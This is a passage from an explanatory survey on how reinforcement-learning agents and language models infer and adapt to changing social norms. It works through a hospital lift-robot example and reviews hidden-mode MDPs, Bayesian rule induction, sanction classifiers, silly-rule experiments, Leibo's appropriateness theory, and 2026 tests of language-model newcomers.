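*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) gave this idea an early mathematical form, the hidden-mode MDP. A hidden-mode MDP consists of a few ordinary MDPs, called modes, that share states and actions. One mode is active at a time. The agent sees the state but not the mode, which changes at random with fixed probabilities that the agent cannot influence. The paper's example is a lift controller, with one mode for the morning rush hour, one for the evening rush hour and one for the rest of the day. For the hospital robot, each mode would be a norm.

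Choi and colleagues point out that nobody can learn in an environment that changes without regularity. They assume that the environment keeps returning to a small number of modes, which also reduces the number of parameters to learn. In a traffic-light problem with 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, their model has 393 parameters, while a general partially observable MDP would have 1,152. Their learning algorithm improved much faster with additional data than the algorithm for the general model.

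The designer has to fix the number of modes at the start, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) lists as a limitation. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) adds that the model fits poorly when the environment includes other learning agents, because every combination of their policies would be a mode. Researchers still use the basic structure. In *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, the hidden modes represent conditions such as congestion and bad weather.

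### Two objections at the lift

Suppose the lift robot knows of two possible norms, and the norm has a 1% chance of changing before each trip. When people disapprove of sharing, they object to 90% of shared rides. When they accept it, they still object to 5%, by mistake. The robot starts out certain that people accept sharing, so on its next ride the probability that they disapprove is 0.01. If the passenger objects, Bayes' rule gives:

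belief that people disapprove = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

With the same rewards as before, sharing averages 0.75 if people accept it and 1 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.5 if they don't. With a belief of *b*, a short-sighted robot that considers only the next ride expects 0.75 − 4.25*b* from sharing, which is positive as long as *b* is below about 0.18. One objection doesn't raise the belief that far, so the robot shares again. A second objection raises it to 0.78, and the robot waits.

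| What has happened | Belief that people disapprove | Expected reward for sharing next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | +0.71 |
| One objection | 0.15 | +0.07 |
| One objection, then an accepted ride | 0.02 | +0.63 |
| Two objections | 0.78 | −2.52 |

(The last column allows for another possible change of norm before the next trip.)

The robot that averaged its last ten rides needed 3 objections, and the one that averaged all of them needed 26. After a long run of accepted rides, the Bayesian robot in effect waits as soon as two of its last five rides have drawn objections, just as a robot with a five-ride window does. The Bayesian calculation derives a suitable window from how often norms change and how reliable objections are, so the designer doesn't have to guess one.

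Most of the robot's adaptability comes from assuming a 1% chance that the norm changes. Suppose it started with even odds and assumed the norm never changes. After 100 accepted rides, it would be so confident that it would need 78 objections in a row before it waited, three times as many as the robot that averages. If the assumed chance of change were 5%, a single objection would be enough.

Someone has to supply the chance of change, and a constant chance is a crude model of communities with tipping points, like those in the face-naming experiments. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* describes a variant of the hidden-mode MDP in which each mode lasts for a randomly drawn period. In this variant, a new norm can be less likely to change than an old one.

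### A robot that only waits

Like a forgetting learner, the robot gets no new evidence about sharing once it starts waiting. The belief still moves, but only because the norm might have changed in the meantime. After *n* trips without evidence it is:

0.5 + 0.275 × 0.98ⁿ

The belief falls from 0.78 to 0.60 after 50 trips and approaches 0.5, but it never gets near 0.18. The short-sighted robot therefore waits forever, even if people start accepting shared lifts again the next day. Unlike the averages in a forgetting learner, a belief of 0.5 does at least show that the robot no longer knows which norm holds.

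Watching others would solve this. If the robot saw two others share without an objection right after its own second objection, its belief would drop to 0.04. But if every robot in the hospital ran the same program, they would all wait, and none would see another share. Agents also differ in how well they use such evidence. Li and colleagues found that current language models learn mostly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply.

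### Learning rules from other agents' behaviour

Alcaraz's thesis surveys earlier methods for identifying norms from behaviour, including Bayesian hypothesis tests by Cranefield and colleagues. Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan built a fuller version in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. They start from a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents who each have their own reward function, and give every agent a belief about which norms the group follows. They call the result a norm-augmented Markov game. Each agent tries to maximise:

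own reward − Σ P(norm ν is in force) × C(ν) × (1 if the agent violates ν, otherwise 0)

C(ν) is the penalty the agent assigns to violating norm ν. An agent that is 10% sure of a norm gives this penalty a tenth of the weight it would if it were certain.

To learn the norms, an agent assumes that everyone else follows one shared set of norms and already knows what they are. Both parts of this assumption may be false, but it lets the agent pool its observations of all the others without working out what each one believes about the norms. The agent then looks for behaviour that self-interest would not explain. For example, a hungry agent would be unlikely to keep walking around an apple on someone else's land unless there were a norm against taking other people's apples.

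The agents live in a simulated world with orchards, a river that gets dirty, and territories. Apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many or let the river get too dirty. Some agents look like cleaners, others like farmers, and the rest are "egalitarians". The norms are either prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a cell that contains an apple on someone else's territory, or obligations with a deadline. For example, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

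With 68 candidate norms, there are 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, possible sets of norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid checking every set by updating the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one. Each probability starts at 0.05, and the learner treats a norm as real once its probability reaches 0.95. Getting there takes a combined likelihood ratio of 361 to 1. If each observed action is twice as likely with the norm as without it, nine observations are enough.

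Planning is simplified too. An agent normally collects rewards while respecting the prohibitions it believes are in force. When something such as a dirty river triggers an obligation, the agent stops what it is doing and plans how to fulfil the obligation. It does not plan ahead for obligations that might come up later.

### What the learner got right and wrong

In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It picked up most of them within 300 steps, without any sanctions, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But it also came to believe in many norms that did not exist:

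| Steps | Real norms the learner had found | Share of its believed norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 47% |
| 150 | 57% | 43% |
| 225 | 79% | 34% |
| 300 | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had inferred about four of the five real norms, along with roughly nine that didn't exist. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6% of the norms it inferred were real.

Some of these mistakes came from coincidence. The cleaners did their job, so the river was almost never more than 55% dirty. The learner never saw anyone move when it was, and concluded that moving was then forbidden. Other mistakes came from updating each norm separately. Evidence for "clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty" also supports the same rule with a threshold of 40%, and the learner had no way to decide that one of the two rules was enough to explain the evidence.

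The learner also missed the farmers' obligation to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's confidence in this norm was only about 0.4. It could not tell a norm that people find hard to follow from one that does not exist. This is a serious weakness in a robot that tracks changing norms, because a hospital that was short of staff for a few weeks might look as if it had abandoned some of its norms.

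### Norms that survive and norms that fade

In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave six agents, three of whom knew the norms at the start, limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer who knew none of the norms. The prohibition on taking too many apples passed reliably between generations, even with lifespans of only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and lifespans of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them, although a single newcomer had learned most of them within 300 steps.

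One reason is that everyone can demonstrate a prohibition, but only cleaners can demonstrate a cleaner's duties. With two agents per role, a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from. Another is that the agents handled uncertainty by drawing a random set of norms from their beliefs every 10 steps and following it. Suppose a cleaner is 90% sure that it has to clean the river, and the job spans two of these draws. There is a 19% chance that at least one draw omits the duty and the cleaner leaves the job unfinished. Newcomers then see fewer cleaned rivers, become less sure of the norm, and give up more often.

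The norm faded because the agents kept mistaking each other's doubt for evidence, without any of them deciding to revise it. Conversely, three agents who started with no norms came to agree on some, many of them pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Lift robots that learned this way could keep a ban going by themselves, because each would see the others waiting, assume they knew the norm, and wait too.

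These experiments show norms persisting and drifting as the population turns over, but none of them has the experienced agents switch to a different norm partway through. The update rule has no counterpart to the lift robot's 1%, so an agent that had become nearly certain of a norm could take a long time to drop it.

### Making the belief part of the state

A robot that considered more than the next ride might occasionally share the lift just to find out whether people still objected. The Bayes-adaptive MDP provides a way to plan for this. Each of its states pairs a physical state with a belief, so "occupied lift, belief 0.15" and "occupied lift, belief 0.78" are different states. An action changes the belief as well as the physical state, so the best policy for this larger problem accounts for how much the agent would gain from better information.

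A rough calculation shows what such a policy might look like. Suppose the robot is sure that people disapprove, and tests this by sharing once every *N* trips. Each test costs 3.5 on average while people still disapprove. If they change their minds, the robot misses out on 0.75 per trip for about *N*/2 trips before its next test. The average loss per trip is then about:

3.5/*N* + 0.01 × 0.75 × *N*/2

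This is lowest when *N* is about 31. Since a period of disapproval lasts 100 trips on average, the robot would deliberately break the norm about three times per period. This is optimal under the reward function, but passengers might object to it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell use a Bayes-adaptive MDP to define what it means to be good at reading norms. The agent does not know its normative environment, θ = (C, σ, π\*). The classification function C labels each action in each state as permissible or not. The sanctioning scheme σ gives the probabilities of the various responses to a violation. The resulting behaviour of all agents, π\*, must be an equilibrium, meaning no agent could do better by changing its behaviour alone. The agent's reward combines its material payoff with the sanctions it can expect under the true θ.

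This is richer than the lift example, where the robot knew how often people objected under each norm and only had to infer C. A belief about both C and σ can also allow for passengers who still disapprove but have stopped objecting. (C looks only at the current state and action, so a norm about a sequence, such as the delivery norm, would need some memory in the state.)

The essay stresses that communities change, but its formal definition has a single unknown θ. Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) point out in *DynaMITE-RL* that the standard Bayes-adaptive MDP assumes the unknown stays the same throughout an episode. To follow revisions, the agent also needs a model of how θ changes. Without one, it will have the same problem as the robot that needed 78 objections.

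### Competence and sanction regret

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls an agent ε-normatively competent if, across a given range of communities, it earns within ε of what an agent that knew each community's norms would earn. The essay notes that ε cannot be very small if the only way to learn a rule is to break it.

To see why, suppose half of all hospitals accept shared lifts, and in the other half people object every time. A new robot that tries sharing once loses 4 in the hospitals that object and nothing in the others, an average of 2. If it never tries, it loses 1 per ride in the hospitals that would have accepted it, an average of 0.5 per ride, which adds up to more than 2 if it stays for more than four rides. So for stays of that length, no robot that learns only from its own rides can get ε below 2. The essay gives two reasons to be hopeful about real communities: human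 norms have a lot of structure in common, and people usually have institutions that an outsider can consult.

They measure compliance separately, using sanction regret. This is the number of sanctionable actions, punished or not, that the agent takes beyond those in the equilibrium behaviour π\*, with later actions counting for less.

A robot can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. A robot that never shares a lift has zero sanction regret in every hospital but is not very competent, because it wastes time wherever people would have let it share. A robot that shares only with passengers who are too polite to object could be highly competent and have a large sanction regret. The robot that tests the norm every 31 trips gives up some compliance for competence, and a designer who minds this would have to add a penalty for violations that nobody punishes.

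### Asking instead of inferring

Asking avoids both the endless waiting and the deliberate violations. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies agents that cannot always observe the rewards they receive, such as a robot whose passengers are annoyed but say nothing. Some of these agents can find out their reward with an "ask" action. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that, in general, accepting a penalty for asking may not be enough to reveal the reward, because that can also depend on circumstances, such as whether the ward manager is on duty.

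If asking reduces the lift robot's reward by 0.1, instead of the 3.5 it loses by testing, then by the same rough formula it should ask about every 5 trips. It would then notice a change much sooner without bothering any passengers.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes Model Specification Institutions, organisations that AI agents could consult about norms. A citizens' assembly, expert panel or jury would write and maintain a document setting out the norms. The institution would also publish example cases and reward models for training, and run a service that agents could query while they work. Democratic procedures would determine who takes part, much as the law governs jury selection. The essay contrasts this with current efforts to collect "democratic" input, in which AI developers choose the participants.

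One of their examples is an AI agent that picks suppliers for a large retailer. A local politician urges it not to buy from a supplier who opposed the politician's re-election. If a retailers' trade association had set up an institution whose document rejected political pressure, the agent could probably work out the answer from the text. The decision is harder if the politician instead complains that the supplier uses unfair labour practices, because the complaint may be true and the relevant rules may be in dispute. The agent could then send the question to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's verdict and that the institution regularly checks against real verdicts.

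This would help most with norms that an authority settles, such as the marriage law that the Kentucky county clerk applied. But a prediction of what a jury would say is only as current as the jury's latest cases, and no assembly is likely to keep track of what people think about robots in one hospital's lifts. Official answers can also differ from what people enforce. The essay itself says that agents need to watch how people punish, partly to see whether the announced classifications are still in effect. So even an agent that could consult an institution would need a belief about σ. Nobody has tested whether such institutions would work.

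### Too many beliefs to plan for

The state explosion of the product MDP is worse in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where the state includes the robot's beliefs about which norms are in force. With 20 norms that each have two versions, a robot with 10,000 physical states had about 10¹⁰ product states. If the robot instead keeps a separate probability for each norm, rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 11²⁰ combinations of beliefs and almost 7 × 10²⁴ states in total.

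Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, study when the problem is easier. They define the information horizon as the worst-case number of steps until the agent has nothing left to learn. After that, the agent can follow the best ordinary policy, so a short horizon means less planning. An agent whose community can always revise its norms never reaches that point, but it can still use their other idea, which is to merge similar beliefs. The lift robot would lose little by treating beliefs of 0.75 and 0.78 as the same.

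A different approach is to plan only from the current belief. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) have the agent repeatedly draw a possible world at random according to its belief and simulate what would happen there. For the hospital robot, each draw would be one complete list of 20 norms, so it would never have to go through all the million possible lists. Guez and colleagues prove that the agent's choices approach the best possible ones as the number of simulations grows. In a standard maze, their method earned 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier method. On the smallest problem, it was barely ahead. These environments did not change over time.

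Liang and colleagues handle change by training a neural network to produce an approximate belief about a hidden factor that stays fixed for a while and then changes. The network learns from many practice environments of this kind. In one test, a reward alternated between two places in a grid. An earlier method that assumed a fixed environment reached the first place and stayed there after the reward moved, while the new method followed the reward. They also tested the method on simulated robots that helped a person whose itch kept moving.

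Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents need even less computation because they don't plan over beliefs. Some follow every norm whose probability is above a threshold, so they can miss that a ban has ended, as the short-sighted lift robot does. Others explore because they draw norms at random. After two objections, a lift robot of this kind would still share on its next trip 23% of the time. This would let it discover that a ban had ended, but it would annoy more passengers while the ban lasted.

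An approximate belief may also misrepresent how uncertain the agent should be. *BAPR* (2026), a method for controlling machines whose dynamics change suddenly, uses a simplified filter over a few hidden modes. According to its description, the result should not be read as a calibrated probability. This matters if a designer wants the robot to ask for help whenever its belief is close to 0.5.

### When the true norm is not on the list

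All these methods assign probability only to norms that somebody listed or that training covered. Arumugam and Singh state that the truth must be among the agent's hypotheses. The lift robot's model, for example, doesn't include the norm against blocking the corridor while waiting. It does allow for a stray objection to waiting, with a 1% chance under either of the norms it lists. Because both norms make the objection equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief unchanged, even after a thousand objections.

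The robot could still notice a problem. Ten objections in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under both norms, which suggests that neither fully explains them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no concept of distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian learner would look for the least bad explanation among the preferences it knows about. The paper's learner also estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the person's behaviour. If none explains it well, the learner has low confidence in all of them and learns less from the push.

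Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when a wrong hypothesis fits fairly well, and that the risk grows as the robot's set of hypotheses becomes more flexible. The 1% chance of change adds this flexibility. If people object only to robots carrying waste bins, and the robot does not record what it is carrying, it can explain a single objection as a mistake and a cluster of objections as a norm that changed and then changed back.

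Learning less from a reaction also doesn't tell the robot what caused it. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), says that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that a single correction provides very little data for this. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could supply the prior over norms, so that the candidates would no longer be limited to combinations of a few hand-picked predicates. After people in the corridor had objected to the robot ten times, it could ask a language model what they might mind about a robot standing there.

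## Learning from sanctions: a trained classifier and a theory without rewards

When people in a corridor keep objecting to a waiting robot, a language model's explanation of what bothers them is only a guess. Their reactions are better evidence, because they object to some robots and leave others alone. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn norms from such reactions without a list of candidate norms. These agents are still trained to maximise rewards. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who took part in that study, and other colleagues have since argued that people follow norms without maximising any reward.

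### Learning from everyone's punishments

Vinitsky and colleagues use a Markov game in which agents can punish each other. Whenever one agent is close enough to punish another, the game records disapproval if it does and approval if it doesn't. Every agent receives the whole record, including punishments it did not see. The paper compares this to drivers honking at each other. If cars stored every honk in a shared database, a self-driving car could learn the customs of each city.

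Each agent in their Classifier Norm Model has two neural networks. The classifier looks at what the potential punisher saw just before deciding, and estimates how likely the group is to disapprove. The policy network chooses the agent's actions, with the classifier's verdict as an extra input. On top of its rewards from the game, the agent receives:

- +α if it punishes someone and the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5
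- −β if it punishes someone and the estimate is below 0.5

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agent gets no extra reward for complying with the norm. It learns to comply because punishment from other agents lowers its reward.

Punishments are rare, so Vinitsky and colleagues give them the same total weight in training as the much more common approvals. A well-trained classifier's estimate therefore rises above 0.5 whenever agents punish a behaviour more often than average. Suppose agents punish at 2% of all opportunities, but at 5% of those involving an agent that has stopped working. The estimate for such an agent would be about 0.72, even though it goes unpunished 95% of the time. This would help in a hospital where most passengers are too polite to object. But if people became stricter about everything at once, the classifications would stay the same.

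People also seem to learn from watching others punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* studies whether people can learn general rules of enforcement from this and apply them to new kinds of violation.

### Berries and pollution

In one of the two test games, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone can do better if the field is mostly one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green ones, and all would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and can turn grey when they eat, which makes freeloaders easy to spot. In the other game, agents have to clean up one of two kinds of pollution to make apples grow, and no apples grow if they clean both equally.

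Agents punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

In both games, agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary reinforcement learners. In the berry game, the most common colour covered more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier punished about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from how they used punishments.

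The classifier reinforced whatever pattern of punishment appeared early. In some runs the field turned mostly blue, although every agent preferred red or green.

### Following a change in what people punish

A classifier like this could in principle adapt to a change of norm. Suppose a group that punishes agents for planting green berries starts to punish them for planting red ones instead. The new records include punishments of red agents, so further training raises the classifier's estimate for red. The agents then earn α for punishing red planters, and red planters learn to stop. Nobody has to list the new norm in advance, but violations have to be recognizable from a single image, which is all the classifier receives. It would miss a norm about a sequence of events, such as the hospital's delivery norm, unless the earlier events left a visible trace. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest using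 short video clips.

A public record can also spare people some annoyance. Suppose 50 hospital robots pool their experience and judge sharing by the last 10 rides taken by any of them. Three objections are then enough for all 50 robots, whereas separate records would require three per robot, or 150 in total. Pooling does not help if the robots average over all their rides. With 100 accepted rides each, they would need just over 1,250 objections in total, still about 25 per robot.

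But Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, while the agents continued to learn. When the classifier kept learning in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose sharply at first and then fell. The researchers are not sure why, but offer two possible explanations. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves. Alternatively, agents may quickly learn to cooperate while others are still punishing at random, so the classifier learns to recommend punishing cooperators.

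A frozen classifier cannot follow later changes in a norm, and it gives agents a reason to resist them, since they keep earning α for enforcing the old norm. In the experiments, the frozen classifier went on predicting punishments fairly well, which suggests that the norms hardly changed. Vinitsky and colleagues did not deliberately change a norm to test the effect. Mixing old records into the training data might prevent forgetting, but it would also slow the response to a real change in the norm.

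### Rules without a reason

The blue fields show that a group can enforce a norm that serves nobody's preferences. Human groups have many norms with no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as which colour to wear to a funeral. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) calls these silly rules, and contrasts them with important rules, such as those against harming others. An agent that reasons from a principle such as "avoid harm" might work out some important rules for itself. But it would have to learn the right colour for a funeral from people, and could not foresee that the colour will change, because nothing in the principle favours one colour over another.

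An agent also can't safely ignore rules that look silly. Köster and colleagues mention that some Latin American groups add ash when they cook maize. The cooks generally say only that it is their tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal.

To study how such rules affect learning, Köster and colleagues put agents in a world with 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous. An agent that eats it sees no change in its rewards for 100 steps, and then gets only 1 point from each berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it is hard to tell which one caused the drop.

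Some groups had a taboo against only the poisonous berry, and others also had one against a harmless berry. Agents that broke a taboo appeared in a different colour to the other agents. Any agent that was punished lost 35 points. The punisher gained a net 15 points if the target had broken a taboo and lost 20 if it had not.

| Taboos | Poisonous berries | Punishment of innocent agents |
|---|---|---|
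| None | Agents never learned to avoid them | Fell fastest |
| Poisonous berry | Agents learned to avoid them | Fell, but some groups relapsed |
| Poisonous berry and a harmless one | Agents avoided them better | Fell and stayed low |

The extra taboo seems to have helped by giving agents more practice at recognising and punishing violations. Groups with both taboos also earned more in total, but only in the middle stages of training. Enforcing a pointless rule lowers the group's total, since even a correct punishment loses the group 20 points overall.

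These taboos never changed, and the environment classified behaviour for the punishers, who only had to recognise a coloured agent. If the environment had switched the taboo to another berry, the punishers could have carried on as before, and only the eaters would have had to relearn. In a human community, the punishers have to learn the new norm too. Köster and colleagues leave norm change to future work.

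However, silly rules might help an agent interpret a change in sanctions. Köster and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which silly rules that imposed little burden made groups more robust by giving members more chances to see whether the group was enforcing its rules. A hospital robot could use silly rules similarly. If passengers stop objecting to shared lifts but still object to trivial breaches of etiquette, they have probably come to accept sharing. If all the objections stop together, people may just be tired of complaining.

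### Acting without a reward

Leibo and colleagues propose a theory in which people have no built-in reward to maximise. They model a person as something like a language model that has absorbed a culture and acts by continuing a pattern. The person in effect chooses an action by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

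In one of their examples, Alice is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, eating the banana becomes more likely. This process doesn't assign the apple a penalty or weigh one against Alice's hunger. If she saw a plate instead of the banana, she would not need to remember that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned what plates are for.

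This idea can get around some of the gaps in reward functions. In a longer version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) discuss a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones it finds on the floor. In 2016, AI safety researchers considered this hard because they assumed a designer would have to put the distinction into a reward function. A language model can already predict that someone is more likely to want the phone, and a designer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

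Sanctions also work differently in this theory. In *NormGym*'s compliance reward, a sanction matters because it subtracts λ from the reward of the agent that receives it. For Leibo and colleagues, a sanction is information that makes some behaviour a less likely continuation, for bystanders as well as for its target. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also learn from punishments aimed at others, but they need a reward to act on what they have learned.

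### Norms in memory and norms in weights

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people follow but cannot state precisely. Laws are explicit, while the right distance to stand from someone in conversation is implicit.

In the theory, a new explicit norm is a memory, and it affects behaviour when the person recalls it. This is like a language model adapting to text in its prompt, which leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. A legislature can pass a new law in a day, and people can follow it as soon as they hear of it. Implicit norms are stored in the weights and change slowly, through repetition. An explicit norm that people follow often enough can become implicit, so they no longer have to think about it.

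A lift robot that runs on a language model could therefore adapt without a single objection if the hospital added a line to its prompt saying that robots now wait for an empty lift. But Leibo and colleagues think that implicit norms usually override explicit ones when they conflict, and they note that changing a language model's weights is a more robust way to get a behaviour than prompting. If the robot's weights strongly favoured sharing, it might still share lifts despite the new line.

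Those weights also reflect the age of the training text. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model trained only on material from 1950 would have very different implicit norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same concern about reinforcement learners that learn what behaviour is normal from a body of text. Children's stories only 10 or 20 years old may contain outdated norms about parenting.

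### Does a reward theory need a fixed reward?

Leibo and colleagues criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that the reward function it infers is stationary. Their example is a person who chooses rock music at one time and electronic music later. The obvious explanation is that the person's taste changed, but a method that infers a single unchanging preference cannot represent that change. In their own theory, new memories and a new social setting change which choice is the most likely continuation.

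This is a fair criticism of the standard method. If a robot watched hospital porters share lifts for six months and then avoid sharing for six months, it might conclude that they had been indifferent all year. But the criticism is weaker as an argument against rewards in general. Carroll and colleagues showed that a fixed reward function can reproduce any pattern of changing rewards if the state includes enough history. For example, a listener's reward could depend on both the song and the people they spend time with, so their choices could change while the function stays the same.

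Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance*, describe the main explanations of why people follow norms in terms of reinforcement learning. They ask which part of a decision a norm changes. A norm might change what people expect to happen after an action, how rewarding they find the result, the value they attach to the action out of habit, or which actions they consider.

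Morris and Cushman suggest that some changes are slower than others because fewer kinds of experience can change rewards and habitual values than can change expectations. Someone who hears that passengers now object to sharing can expect an objection on the very next ride, but a habit of sharing may take many bad rides to fade. So the difference in speed between explicit and implicit norms does not by itself favour a theory without rewards.

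*Two neurocomputational building blocks of social norm compliance* (Colombo, 2013) suggests how the brain might combine a reward with a changing context. Bayesian systems form beliefs about the social situation, and reinforcement learning uses those beliefs to learn how to comply. The lift robot with a belief about the current norm combines beliefs and reinforcement learning in much the same way.

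Leibo and colleagues reply that their theory is simpler because it needs only pattern completion, while a reward theory needs both a process that maximises reward and a reward function that the modeller supplies. This comparison seems to understate the complexity of pattern completion, since a language model's vast number of learned weights have to account for everything that the reward function would otherwise explain. The theory does have an advantage in explaining where preferences come from, since reward theories often take them as given.

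### What evidence could separate the views

Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour, and they claim that their theory can account for everything that reward theories explain. If they are right, no experiment can decide between the two kinds of theory in general, though experiments can still test particular versions.

One approach is to separate the information in a sanction from the loss it imposes. *Punish and Voice* reports an experiment in which players could contribute to a common fund, under conditions that included punishment and messages. Punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a signal about the norm. This fits the idea that sanctions inform people, but a reward theorist could say that players learned from the signal what would get them punished next. The study's simulation used agents that responded to both self-interest and the norm.

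Another approach is to see how long other people's influence lasts. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman compare a model in which other people's judgments sway a choice temporarily with one in which those judgments change a person's underlying values. If the effect disappeared as soon as the person stopped thinking about those judgments, a change in values would explain it poorly. But a lasting effect would fit either view, because Leibo and colleagues also allow for stored memories and gradual changes to the weights.

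A stricter test would show people different examples of behaviour while keeping their payoffs the same, then let them choose in private, where they gain nothing by matching others. Leibo and colleagues call a person sensitive to convention if replacing their memories of one behaviour with memories of another makes the second more likely. If the examples changed people's choices, that would count against a theory based on material payoffs alone. A reward theorist could still add a reward for conformity afterwards, so researchers would need to fix both models in advance and compare how well they predict behaviour after a norm changes.

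People may use more than one mechanism. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, note that existing theories appeal to reinforcement learning, the reduction of prediction errors, shared intentions and specialised adaptations, and they propose a framework that allows for several.

Leibo and colleagues leave two of their claims about whole populations as conjectures: that a population with an established norm will tend to keep it, and that newcomers will adopt the norms they find. Neither concerns how quickly people follow a norm that changes. In the theory, a norm changes when enough people act together to create new precedents. How quickly the changed norm becomes implicit depends on how experience alters the weights, which they leave to future experiments. The conjecture about newcomers is easier to test, and researchers have started to place language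 models in communities with unfamiliar norms.

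## Language models entering an unfamiliar community: two tests from 2026

Leibo and colleagues expect newcomers to pick up a community's norms by watching whom it sanctions. Two research groups, both including Gillian Hadfield, have tested whether language models can do this. In both tests, a model joins agents who already share a norm and has to work it out from what they do and how they react. In the main experiments, the model gets no retraining and no list of possible norms, so whatever it learns has to go into its prompt. The norms are arbitrary, like the silly rules about berries, so the model can't recall them from its training text.

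### A debate with an entry requirement

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had language models debate difficult exam questions. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano already knew the norm, and the newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The newcomer saw the other agents' answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly, if its last message had followed the norm. Otherwise it saw only "No response." In each run of 50 questions, the newcomer only watched at first, then took part more and more often.

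Of the 48 norms, 38 were writing instructions that a program can check, such as including a check mark, staying under 30 words, using the word "true" exactly twice or beginning with "Great question!" The other ten involved invented words. For example, the newcomer had to begin with "gramblix", or write "drendal" instead of "and".

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when they used a version of Claude Sonnet, a far stronger model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

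### Four normative modules

They then added a normative module, in which a second model rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the norm before the others see it. They built four versions and ran them with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B as the second model.

The simplest method, Direct Edit, shows the second model some past conversations and prompts it to make the draft consistent with them, without stating a rule. It was also the most reliable, following the norm 61% of the time on average.

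Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm and then edits the draft to match. It followed the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every later edit.

The Contrastive module compares messages that followed the norm with newcomer messages that the group refused to answer. Its results were very uneven. With Qwen3 8B, it followed a norm about a star symbol 79% of the time and one about a star emoji 0% of the time. The module's instructions may be part of the cause, since they call for plain text without special characters, while about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji.

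The Theory of Mind module records what the newcomer believes the norm is, what it is still unsure of, and what each of the other agents seems to believe, then combines these notes into one rule. It did especially well with symbols, but its instructions tell the model to look for small tokens and symbols and to ignore length, which made some norms easier for it and others harder. If each module counts equally in the reported averages, the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules together averaged about 48%.

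The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of module. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69% across the modules, and the other two about 35%. So did the kind of norm:

| What the norm required | How often the newcomer complied |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Hitting an exact count | 17% |

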